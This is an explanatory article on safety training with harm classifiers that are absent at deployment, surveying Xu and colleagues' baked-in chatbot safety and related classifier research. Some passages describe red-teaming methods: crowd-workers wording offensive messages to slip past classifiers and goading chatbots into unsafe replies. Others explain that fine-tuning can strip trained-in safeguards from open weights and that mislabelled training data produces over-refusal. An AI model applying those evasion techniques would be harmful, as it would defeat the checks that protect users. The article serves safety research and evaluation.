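# Safety training with harm classifiers that are absent at deployment

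## Why a classifier may be present in training and absent in use

A harm classifier is a model that labels or scores a text by how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots commonly use one to check messages between the chatbot and its users and block those it flags. Developers can also use a harm classifier to prepare training data or to score the model's attempts during training. A classifier used only for these purposes, and left out of the finished product, is a training-time classifier. The aim is to train a model that behaves safely without a filter.

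The chatbot itself is a language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts when predictions turn out wrong. In pretraining, the model acquires general knowledge and fluency from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, often conversations in which each message comes with a target response that training pushes the model to produce. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which needs no target. The model writes a response, a person or another program gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

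A model that learns to predict human conversation also learns to predict insults, and it will produce them. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI Research, addresses this problem, and most of its remedies start from a harm classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one, in which people collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer a rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. It typically returns a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

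### The same classifier in two places

In a two-stage system, a language model generates replies and a separate classifier screens them during use. Xu and colleagues built a version that also checked the user's message. When the classifier flagged either the message or the reply, the system sent a stock reply, either a non-committal apology or a non-sequitur that invited the user to talk about something else. The underlying model was unchanged and could still generate insults, but the classifier kept them from reaching the user.

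Xu and colleagues' alternative, "baked-in" safety, uses a classifier to alter the training data. Wherever the classifier flags the last message or the target response in a training conversation, they replace the target with a non-sequitur. In one example, the message is "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply returns the hatred. The new reply proposes a chat about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops. The model then trains on the altered conversations. Xu and colleagues assume access to a safety classifier during training but not at deployment, so when someone later sends a hateful message, the model has to change the subject using only what it learned in training. In their tests it mostly did, and the baked-in model was safer than the other generative models they compared and about as engaging.

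Replacing the target response in a flagged conversation with a safe one is only one way to use a classifier during training. The simplest way is to delete flagged texts before training begins. Developers can also give flagged text less weight in training, or leave the text intact and tag it with a control token for its label. The operator then fixes this token at "safe" when the model is deployed. In reinforcement learning, the classifier's output can serve as the reward, so the classifier scores what the model writes instead of what people wrote.

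### Reasons for leaving the classifier out

Xu and colleagues argued, in part, that a separate safety layer makes an open-source chatbot harder to share, because the developer has to package two models and everyone who runs the chatbot has to set up both. They added that users can simply ignore or remove the layer.

That last point matters more now that developers publish the weights of very capable models for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that input and output filters are well worth releasing alongside these models, but calls them "trivial" for users to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that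 continues to apply after release.

Trained-in safety is harder to remove than a filter, though perhaps not by as much as this suggests. Tse and colleagues warn that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. Durability seems to depend partly on what the classifier did. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights). The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps or fewer. But this result concerns technical knowledge, which is slow to relearn. For simpler propensities such as toxicity, Casper and colleagues conclude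 that filtering does not build durable safeguards. Fine-tuning would therefore probably undo a chatbot's trained-in politeness much more easily than it would teach virology to a model that never learned it.

In 2020, the remaining practical objection to running a classifier at deployment was the compute it required, and that requirement has grown along with the classifiers. Many are now guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual production arrangement as one filter on the user's prompt and another on the response, each needing its own pass through the guard model. OpenAI reports that in some of its launches, safety reasoning, in which a model works through a policy before classifying content, took as much as 16% of total compute.

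Engineers can reduce the computation a classifier requires. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that a slower model should review. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard model trained to reason without writing its reasoning out. It ran 19.4 times faster than the model it learned from when handling one request at a time. The computation and memory a classifier needs are a stronger reason to leave it out on a phone with little memory than in a large company's data centre.

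Moving the classifier into training also lets a developer use a stronger one. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety that Columbia University and Mozilla held in San Francisco in November 2024. They distinguish "online" classifiers, which run while people use the system, from "offline" ones, which run during development, and name latency as the main difference. Users don't have to wait for an offline classifier to finish, so it can be slower and stronger. Their example is a developer who runs LlamaGuard, with 1 billion parameters, in production and ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, offline. They add that a stronger offline model is useful because a classifier that misses something in production will also miss it in the training data.

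Running a classifier offline can take little computation compared with training the model. O'Brien and colleagues first ran a keyword search that cleared more than 90% of documents, then sent only the rest to a classifier. They estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. A developer does this filtering once, however many people use the model afterwards.

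Xu and colleagues also gave a less practical reason than the others. They argued that, in the long run, safety should be part of the dialogue model itself, which should detect when it is about to produce something unsafe. They offered this as a view of where the field should go and did not test it separately.

They also acknowledged that any improvement to a separate classifier benefits the chatbot at once. With a training-time classifier, the developer must retrain the model before a better version or a revised policy has any effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the two approaches as successive lines of defence, with safeguards "baked into the model parameters" first and monitoring during use second. It rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra compute and are somewhat vulnerable to attack. OpenAI trains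 the models it hosts to respond safely and also runs classifiers, so a training-time classifier would supplement the filter. If a developer releases the weights, users can discard the filter, and the training-time classifier's effect on the weights may be the only safeguard left.

### How labelling errors reach the model

If no classifier runs during use, nothing later corrects errors in the training labels. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 texts, 2% are harmful. A classifier that flags 80% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones would mislabel 53,000 texts.

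| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80%. The 4,000 harmful texts it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 5%, which produces 49,000 false positives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25%. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is about 38%.

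A classifier that is right about 95% of harmless texts is still wrong in three out of four of its flags, because the base rate, the proportion of harmful texts in the collection, is low. Harmless texts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of harmless texts it wrongly flags outnumber the harmful texts it correctly flags. On a test set that was half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of about 86%.

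OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores between roughly 76% and 83% for six models on two public moderation test sets. These scores depend on how much harmful text the test sets contain, so a developer who runs the same models on a pretraining corpus, where harmful text is probably rarer, should expect lower precision.

A developer can set a classifier's threshold to allow more false positives or more false negatives. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out text. They also found that a poor classifier could still filter well if they lowered the threshold, which improved recall but reduced precision, and used enough pretraining compute. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately over-filtered to limit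 false negatives. Their stronger filter, which used only keywords, discarded 8.42% of pretraining documents.

Over-filtering is a reasonable choice when the developer intends to delete what the filter catches. In the invented example, deletion leaves 935,000 texts and cuts the harmful share from 2% to about 0.4%, but it also removes one harmless text in twenty. This affects the model little if the lost harmless texts are spread evenly across the collection, but if most of them cover one subject or share one group's way of writing, the model learns much less about that subject or way of writing.

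The 4,000 harmful texts that the classifier missed stay in the training data as ordinary text, and Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might pick up the unwanted content from a few mislabelled examples. Even correct deletions have a side effect. Xu and colleagues observed that their chatbots often copied the user's input, so a model that has never seen offensive language might answer an insult by repeating it.

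Suppose instead that the texts are conversations, and that the developer keeps all 65,000 flagged ones with a refusal as the target response. Of these conversations, 49,000 are harmless. Deleting them would only have deprived the model of those examples, whereas keeping them with refusals trains it to respond wrongly. The model is then likely to over-refuse, declining requests it could have answered safely.

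How bad this gets depends on the pattern of the errors. If they were random, the model would learn to refuse any harmless message about one time in twenty, but classifier errors are rarely random. François and colleagues note that safety classifiers often over-trigger on content about marginalised groups, and a model can learn this pattern and refuse such content nearly every time. The 4,000 false negatives keep their original targets, so where the harm is in the reply, training pushes the model towards producing it.

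The way the training data is mixed can increase the effect of false positives. Xu and colleagues drew altered and unaltered conversations at different rates to control how far training favoured safety over ordinary conversation. If the developer in the invented example drew altered conversations half the time, nearly 38% of the training examples would be refusals of something harmless, compared with about 5% without reweighting.

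A two-stage system with the same classifier would also annoy its users, but its operator could respond to complaints by raising the threshold, and the change would take effect in the next conversation. Once the refusals are trained into the model's weights, the developer has no threshold to adjust and has to relabel the data and train again.

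## How classifiers learned to label offensive text, 2017 to 2020

The classifiers that Xu and colleagues used in 2020 grew out of work on moderating online comments. Guard models have since replaced them, so the older classifiers' scores show only what was possible around 2020.

### From ratings to a classifier

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia, built by researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They started with 63 million comments from the talk pages where editors discuss articles and address one another. Only about 1% of a random sample were attacks, and finding enough of them by random sampling would have been expensive, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of these were attacks.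 The combined set had 115,737 comments, of which 11.7% were attacks.

At least ten crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged each comment. They had to pass a test first, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. The researchers also tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Even so, agreement was only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues note that other studies of toxic behaviour online had found similar levels. Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as an attack, and hiring more raters would not remove it.

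The next step is to turn ten votes into one training label. The usual method is to take the majority vote, which gives a comment that seven raters called an attack the same label as one that all ten did. The alternative is to use the share of raters who called it an attack, so the first comment gets 0.7 and the second gets 1. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that shares produced better classifiers, even at predicting the majority vote. A classifier trained on majority votes outputs the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on shares outputs the predicted fraction of raters who would.

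Their best classifiers counted short sequences of characters, which probably handles misspelt expletives better than counting whole words. This simple method was about as good as the pooled judgements of three crowd-workers. By 2019, researchers could start from a pretrained network such as BERT. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) added a two-class output layer to BERT and fine-tuned the whole network on Wikipedia Toxic Comments.

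Wikipedia Toxic Comments also came from the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, and contains about 150,000 talk-page comments labelled for several kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and obscenity. Dinan and colleagues merged these into one "offensive" class, about 10% of the comments, and called the rest safe. Their BERT classifier had an F1 of 83.4% on the offensive class, compared with 71.4% for fastText, an older method that averages the representations of individual words. The gap is smaller when F1 is averaged over both classes in proportion to their size (96.7% against 94.8%), because most comments are safe and both classifiers label those accurately. Dinan and colleagues and later Xu and colleagues therefore preferred the F1 of the offensive class, and all F1 scores below are for that class.

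The last step is to choose a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, where false positives and false negatives are equal in number. The classifier then flags as many comments as the raters would, which suited their purpose of estimating how common attacks are. At this threshold, precision and recall were both 63%, and the false-positive rate was 0.34%. A developer who used the same threshold to clean training data would leave 37% of the attacks in.

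### Perspective API

Developers who did not want to build a classifier could send text to Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw intended it for publishers and forums, but language-model developers adopted it too. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman says companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. The service closes at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

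Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to notes that the software project ModsysML copied from the documentation for Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, three to ten raters tag each training comment. The label is the share who call it toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which used Perspective to score at least 80 gigabytes of text, the toxicity model was a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns. Jigsaw had trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Jigsaw had also calibrated it by adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 should be toxic.

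The score is therefore a probability and does not measure severity. A score of 0.9 means that nearly every reader would call the comment toxic, so a mild but unmistakable insult can outscore a veiled threat that half the readers miss. A developer who deletes everything above 0.9 removes the comments that readers most agree are toxic, which may not be the most harmful ones. Perspective has separate scores for severe toxicity and for threats, but these are also probabilities.

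Calibration also holds only for the kind of reader and question that produced the labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) asked its own participants how toxic a set of comments was, and counted a comment as toxic if the median answer was at least "moderately toxic". The toxic share rose with Perspective's score, but it never exceeded the benign share, even among the highest-scoring comments. One comment, "holy shit, you are perfect!", scored 0.83 although every rater found it not at all toxic. Another scored 0.21 with an expletive run together with the word around it, and 0.93 with spaces around the expletive.

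These examples suggest that Perspective relied heavily on recognisable swear words. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's later replacement, which reads text byte by byte instead of looking up word fragments in a fixed vocabulary, partly to make it harder to evade with misspellings and disguised words.

Users of Perspective had to choose their own threshold. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated anything above 0.5 as toxic. The notes from ModsysML recommend 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment. For machine-learning researchers who filter training data, they recommend 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias, for instance against comments that mention frequently targeted groups. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation, because the models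 made too many errors, and suggested uses such as helping human moderators decide what to review. Filtering a pretraining corpus is closer to the use it warned against, since nobody can read all the text the classifier flags.

### Writing messages to fool a classifier

A classifier that does well on ordinary comments may fail against people trying to get past it, and chatbots attract such people. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day because users had provoked it into racist and sexist posts. Dinan and colleagues therefore collected training data from people deliberately attacking the classifier, in a repeated cycle they called "build it, break it, fix it".

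The researchers began with their BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia Toxic Comments. In the "break it" step, crd-workers wrote messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe, where offensive meant not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the sender had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points a round and had two attempts at each point, so they could learn from a failure. In the "fix it" step, the researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and the earlier data. They went through both steps three times, collecting 1,000 offensive messages each time. From the second time on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They mixed both sets with harmless chat, using nine safe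 messages for every offensive one.

In the first round, workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 against a classifier with an F1 above 83% on its own test set. By the third round, their average had fallen to 1.6. About 18% of the offensive messages in the comparison set contained profanity, but only 2.6% of the first adversarial round did, and 1.2% of the third. Workers instead used more negation and figurative language, and more remarks that are offensive only to a reader who knows something about the world. One worker wrote of snakes hiding in the grass, a phrase with no offensive words.

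| F1 on the offensive class (%) | Wikipedia Toxic Comments | Messages written with no classifier to beat | Adversarial messages, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia and 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Trained on Wikipedia and 3,000 adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

Both classifiers in the table had the same number of new offensive examples, so the 26-point advantage on adversarial messages comes from the kind of examples. On Wikipedia Toxic Comments, the adversarially trained classifier had higher recall than the original (86% versus 82%) but lower precision (71% versus 85%). In baked-in training, that drop in precision would roughly double the share of replacements that are mistakes, from 15% to 29%.

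Dinan and colleagues also showed that a message that is harmless alone can be cruel as a reply, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?" They gave workers fragments of friendly conversations and asked for offensive continuations that would get past the best classifier so far. In one conversation, a speaker mentions a love of reading, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The average score went back up to 2.89.

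They then trained classifiers on 3,000 of these replies, with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation raised the F1 of the best BERT version from 59.0% to 66.4%. It lowered fastText's from 37.1% to 23.6%, probably because fastText averages all the words together and so can't separate the reply from what came before it.

### Provoking a chatbot

People had written every message in that data, but a classifier that screens a chatbot also has to judge the chatbot's messages. So for their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues had crowd-workers attack a chatbot instead of a classifier. The workers held 14-turn conversations with the chatbot and tried to goad it into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, estimated how much of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels.

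The workers produced 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were labelled offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. The 40% figure reflects the instructions, and ordinary conversations with a chatbot would contain far less offensive language. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages and to 12.9% of their safe ones.

Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which helped little because existing classifiers already caught profanity. New instructions suggested asking open-ended questions about sensitive topics. The workers' messages then became less offensive, while the chatbots' replies became more offensive. Workers also got more offensive replies later in a conversation, apparently because they had found that chatbot's weaknesses.

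Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on the new data with the same basic method as before. They pretrained networks on Reddit discussions, fine-tuned them on labelled messages and stopped when the F1 score on held-out messages was highest. The table gives their results and those of an earlier classifier from Dinan and colleagues, with sizes in parameters.

| F1 on the offensive class (%) | Wikipedia Toxic Comments | Build it, break it, fix it | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue |
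|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, with context, 218 million | 81.2 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Older datasets only, 256 million | 85.0 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Older datasets only, 622 million | 84.8 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Older datasets plus machine-labelled text, 622 million | 83.1 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| With the new dialogues, last message only, 622 million | 83.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| With the new dialogues and context, 622 million | 83.3 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

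The classifier trained on the new dialogues scored 80.8% on them, while the best classifier without that training scored 61.5%. On Wikipedia Toxic Comments, the two scored almost the same, 83.3% and 83.1%, so a developer who tested only on those comments would have missed the gap. More than doubling the number of parameters made no difference on the new dialogues.

The 61.5% figure came from a classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on human labels plus labels that their best existing classifier had assigned to large collections of conversations. It scored less than a point higher on the new dialogues than the 622-million-parameter version trained without the machine-generated labels, and it scored lower on both older test sets in the table. This is not surprising if the existing classifier could not recognise the subtler attacks, since its labels would then contain little information about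 them.

Adding the new dialogues to the training data of the single-turn version, which sees only the last message, raised F1 by 17.6 points, from 60.7% to 78.3%. Adding the earlier messages as context raised it another 2.5 points, so context mattered less than the new examples did. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most, but their comparison does not show that the examples helped because they were adversarial. The new examples were also the only training examples taken from conversations between people and chatbots, and they came from the same collection as the test set, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge helps to explain the result. To isolate the adversarial element, they would have needed a set of friendly conversations with the same chatbots, similar to the comparison set that Dinan and colleagues collected.

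The small gain from context also applies only to this dataset. Dinan and colleagues saw a gain of 7.4 points, but they had asked workers to continue a friendly conversation with offensive messages that a strong classifier would miss, and hiding the offence in the context was an effective way to do that.

Xu and colleagues recommended the new classifier for real use because its test set most resembled a deployed chatbot's conversations. That argument is weaker for a classifier used during training. If the training data consists of Reddit threads, the classifier has to label what people write to each other, and its performance on conversations where people provoke a chatbot is only indirect evidence that it can.

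### Offensive text and harmful text

A chatbot can do harm without being rude. Xu and colleagues chose topics that they thought a chatbot should avoid because it might upset people or give dangerous advice: politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Pairs of crowd-workers discussed these topics in 131 conversations, which yielded 1,811 examples. The safety classifier flagged 9.61% of the examples.

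This result shows that offensive language and sensitive subjects overlap very little, so a classifier for one is a poor detector of the other. It does not show that the classifier missed nine harmful examples in ten. Most people can discuss religion without harming anyone, and presumably most of the workers were polite, in which case the classifier was right to let the examples pass. To detect sensitive subjects, Xu and colleagues had to train a separate topic classifier, using the subject of each Reddit forum as the label for its posts. It found 88.5% of the political examples and 71% of those about medical advice, but only 32% of those about sex and relationships.

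The gap comes from what the raters had to judge. Perspective's raters judged whether a comment would drive someone out of a discussion, and Dinan and colleagues asked theirs what would be unacceptable to say to a new acquaintance. Neither group of raters judged whether a statement was true or whether acting on it would hurt the reader, so a polite reply that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine could pass both tests.

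Journalists who tried an early version of Perspective found similar gaps. MIT Technology Review reported that "Trump sucks" scored 96% and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21%. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "This is awesome" scored 3%, and adding an expletive raised its score to 98%. The journalists picked these sentences to expose weaknesses, so the scores cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The scores are consistent with a model trained on ratings of rudeness, which could miss Holocaust denial when it is phrased calmly.

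An offence classifier would miss politely written instructions for making a weapon, so a language model trained with it would have the same gap. Removing such instructions requires a classifier that labels dangerous content, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues used to find text related to biological threats.

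## Training a chatbot on a classifier's labels: the 2020 experiments

Xu and colleagues started from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Facebook had pretrained it on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned it on much smaller collections of polite conversations between crowd-workers. The fine-tuning improved its behavior in ordinary use. When the models replied to the openings of Reddit discussions, a classifier flagged 19.3% of the pretrained model's replies and 10.0% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuning did not help when people tried to provoke the chatbot. Human judges found 57.2% of the pretrained model's replies acceptable and 55.0% of the fine-tuned model's.

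Training on polite conversations in the last stage was therefore not enough, and Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using a classifier's labels to change the training data.

### Deleting, tagging and replacing

Every procedure begins by running a harm classifier over the training examples, each of which is a conversation so far plus a target response.

Removal:

1. Run the classifier on the conversation so far and on the target response.
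2. If it flags either, delete the example.
3. Train on the rest.

Xu and colleagues also tried filtering by author instead of by message. They deleted every post by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

Control token:

1. Add the word "Safe" or "Unsafe" to each example, according to the classifier's label.
2. Train on all the examples, so that the model learns which kind of response goes with which word.
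3. When people use the model, add "Safe" to every conversation.

Replacement, which is the baked-in method:

1. Run the classifier on the last message and on the target response.
2. If it flags either, replace the target with a non-sequitur, whose suggested topic comes at random from a list of 1,087 that people had judged safe.
3. Train as usual, with a weight that sets how often training draws the altered examples.

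In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a message calls a man ugly, with an expletive, and the original reply is "So are you!" The table shows how each procedure handles this exchange and an invented one in which somebody answers the same message with a rebuke.

| Procedure | Original reply: "So are you!" | Invented reply: "That's a cruel thing to say." |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Example deleted | Example deleted |
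| Control token | Kept and tagged "Unsafe" | Kept, and tagged "Safe" if the tag describes only the reply |
| Replacement | Target becomes an offer to discuss paddleboarding | Target becomes a similar offer |

The right-hand column shows a drawback of the rules, one that Xu and colleagues did not measure. Removal and replacement both apply whenever a message is offensive, regardless of the reply, so they discard good replies along with bad ones. A model trained by replacement learns to respond to insults only by changing the subject.

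A model trained on data with hostile messages removed doesn't learn how to respond to them. It will still receive them, because people are often ruder to chatbots than to each other, and it then falls back on its general habits. One of these is copying the user's words. Xu and colleagues identified another, which is agreeing with the user more often than contradicting them. When a worker wrote that women belong in the home, the original BlenderBot agreed ("They sure do"), while a baked-in version suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus.

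Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, found a likely reason that chatbots agree with offensive comments. In 2,000 Reddit threads, 42% of people's replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. They suspect that Reddit users who disagree with an offensive comment usually don't reply. Whatever the cause, a model trained on Reddit learns to agree with offensive comments more often than with safe ones.

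Choosing only safe replies does not remove this pattern. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT, a Reddit-trained chatbot with 345 million parameters, on replies that their classifier labelled safe, and tested it on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. The share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. With 500 threads, that rise is only just larger than chance would explain, and the classifier that detected agreement was not very accurate. But human judges saw something similar in BlenderBot, which was the least offensive of the four chatbots they assessed and the most likely to agree.

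A classifier that checks only the reply will pass "I know, right?" even when it agrees with a slur, because the sentence is harmless on its own. Baheti and colleagues reduced agreement to 9.0% by selecting replies that were both safe and neutral in stance, which required a second classifier. Xu and colleagues' removal rule avoids this problem by checking the conversation as well as the reply, but the model then gets no training examples of how to respond to a slur.

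### Small models trained from scratch

Xu and colleagues compared removal with replacement using models of 400 million parameters trained from scratch, because repeating the experiment at full size would have cost too much. Removing flagged utterances left 70% of the pretraining data, and removing all utterances by flagged authors left 30%.

To train the replacement model, Xu and colleagues replaced the targets in half of the flagged examples and deleted the other half, so that non-sequiturs would not make up too much of the training data. If the classifier flagged the same 30% of examples as it did for removal, about 18% of the examples left after deletion had a non-sequitur as the target.

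They then gave each model 2,000 openings of Reddit discussions and counted the replies that a classifier flagged. This was an older classifier by Dinan and colleagues, which they chose because other researchers could easily use it. The table also gives two measures of conversational ability on friendly chats between crowd-workers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts what the person actually said next, so lower is better. Word overlap compares the model's reply with the person's, and higher is better. (The paper calls it F1, but it has nothing to do with detecting harmful text.)

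| 400-million-parameter model | Replies flagged, Reddit (%) | Perplexity, friendly chat | Word overlap, friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After pretraining only* | | | |
| No safety measure | 15.9 | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Flagged authors removed | 11.1 | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Flagged utterances removed | 5.8 | 17.2 | 0.154 |
| Replacement | 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.072 |
| *After fine-tuning on polite conversations* | | | |
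| Flagged authors removed | 6.4 | 12.8 | 0.184 |
| Flagged utterances removed | 6.8 | 13.1 | 0.185 |
| Replacement | 13.2 | 13.4 | 0.187 |
| Replacement, with non-sequiturs mixed into fine-tuning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 0.187 |
| Replacement, with three times as many mixed in | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.186 |

After pretraining, the model trained with replacement had only one of its 2,000 replies flagged (0.05%). But its word overlap with human replies in friendly chat had halved, because it kept changing the subject when nobody had said anything wrong. An offence classifier doesn't flag needless changes of subject, so the low rate doesn't reflect this problem.

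Fine-tuning on ordinary polite conversation eliminated the non-sequiturs, but it also made the model less safe. The share of flagged replies rose from 0.05% to 13.2%, about twice that of the models trained by removal. The model had practised a few thousand conversations in which changing the subject was never the right answer, without being attacked or taught anything offensive. Why it ended up worse than the removal models is harder to explain, since neither kind of model had trained on a reply that the classifier flagged. They may respond differently to hostile messages once the non-sequitur is gone, but Xu and colleagues did not investigate this.

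Mixing non-sequiturs back into the fine-tuning restored the behaviour. At the higher of the two rates, the flagged share dropped to 0.2% while word overlap stayed at 0.186, as good as for the models trained by removal. This result persuaded Xu and colleagues to try the method at full size. It also means that a developer who trains safety into a model has to keep doing so at every later stage of training, including stages that have nothing to do with safety.

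Fine-tuning also changed the result for author removal. Before fine-tuning, removing authors worked much less well than removing utterances, and Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who are usually civil sometimes write something toxic. After fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally, at 6.4% and 6.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 2,000 replies. Author removal discards more than twice as much of the data, so there is still little reason to prefer it.

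No human judges rated these removal and replacement models. It is plausible that removal leaves a chatbot unprepared for hostility, and the 6.8% and 0.2% figures are consistent with that, but they come only from a classifier's labels on replies to Reddit threads. The closest human test was of DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive Reddit forums from its training data. Judges found 52.8% of its replies to hostile conversations acceptable, or 61.7% when it had to write longer replies. BlenderBot, which had no such filtering, scored 55.0%. The two chatbots differ in too many other ways for these scores to show whether removal leaves a chatbot unprepared.

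The control token worked reasonably well at 400 million parameters. The classifier flagged 16.1% of replies with no token, 6.1% with the token set to "Safe", and 74.4% with it set to "Unsafe". The "Safe" result was close to that of deleting utterances, but this method kept all the training data. Anyone who downloads such a model can choose the setting, so the developer has also trained it to produce offensive replies on request.

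The benefit did not carry over well to larger models or harder tests. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the full-size BlenderBot with the "Safe" token, the flagged share fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%. They also trained models with style tokens, and "Calm" reduced the flagged share further, to 3.8%. But when people tried to provoke the chatbot, judges found 60.0% of the calm model's replies acceptable, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model with no token. The "Hostile" token had its expected effect, lowering the acceptable share to 21.1%. Baheti and colleagues independently tested a "safe" token on DialoGPT and found that by itself it left the share of offensive replies unchanged at 29.6%.

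Xu and colleagues called their results on control tokens inconclusive. The results may have been weak because a token signals that the reply should be safe without giving the model any example of a good way to get out of a hostile conversation, whereas replacement shows it the same way thousands of times.

### Choosing how often the model changes the subject

For the full-size chatbot, Xu and colleagues first had to choose between the two stock replies, the apology and the non-sequitur. They then mostly fine-tuned the existing BlenderBot on a mixture of polite conversations and altered examples.

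Xu and colleagues tested each model by showing crowd-workers a pair of conversations, one with that model and one with the original BlenderBot, and asking which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The apologetic model won 40% of these comparisons, a statistically significant loss. The model with non-sequiturs won 46%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The researchers thought the non-sequiturs were more engaging because a new topic gives the user something to talk about, and used them from then on.

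The weight then controlled how readily the model used them.

| Weight on altered examples | Replies flagged, Reddit (%) | Non-sequiturs, Reddit (%) | Non-sequiturs, friendly chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 66.1 | 0.2 |

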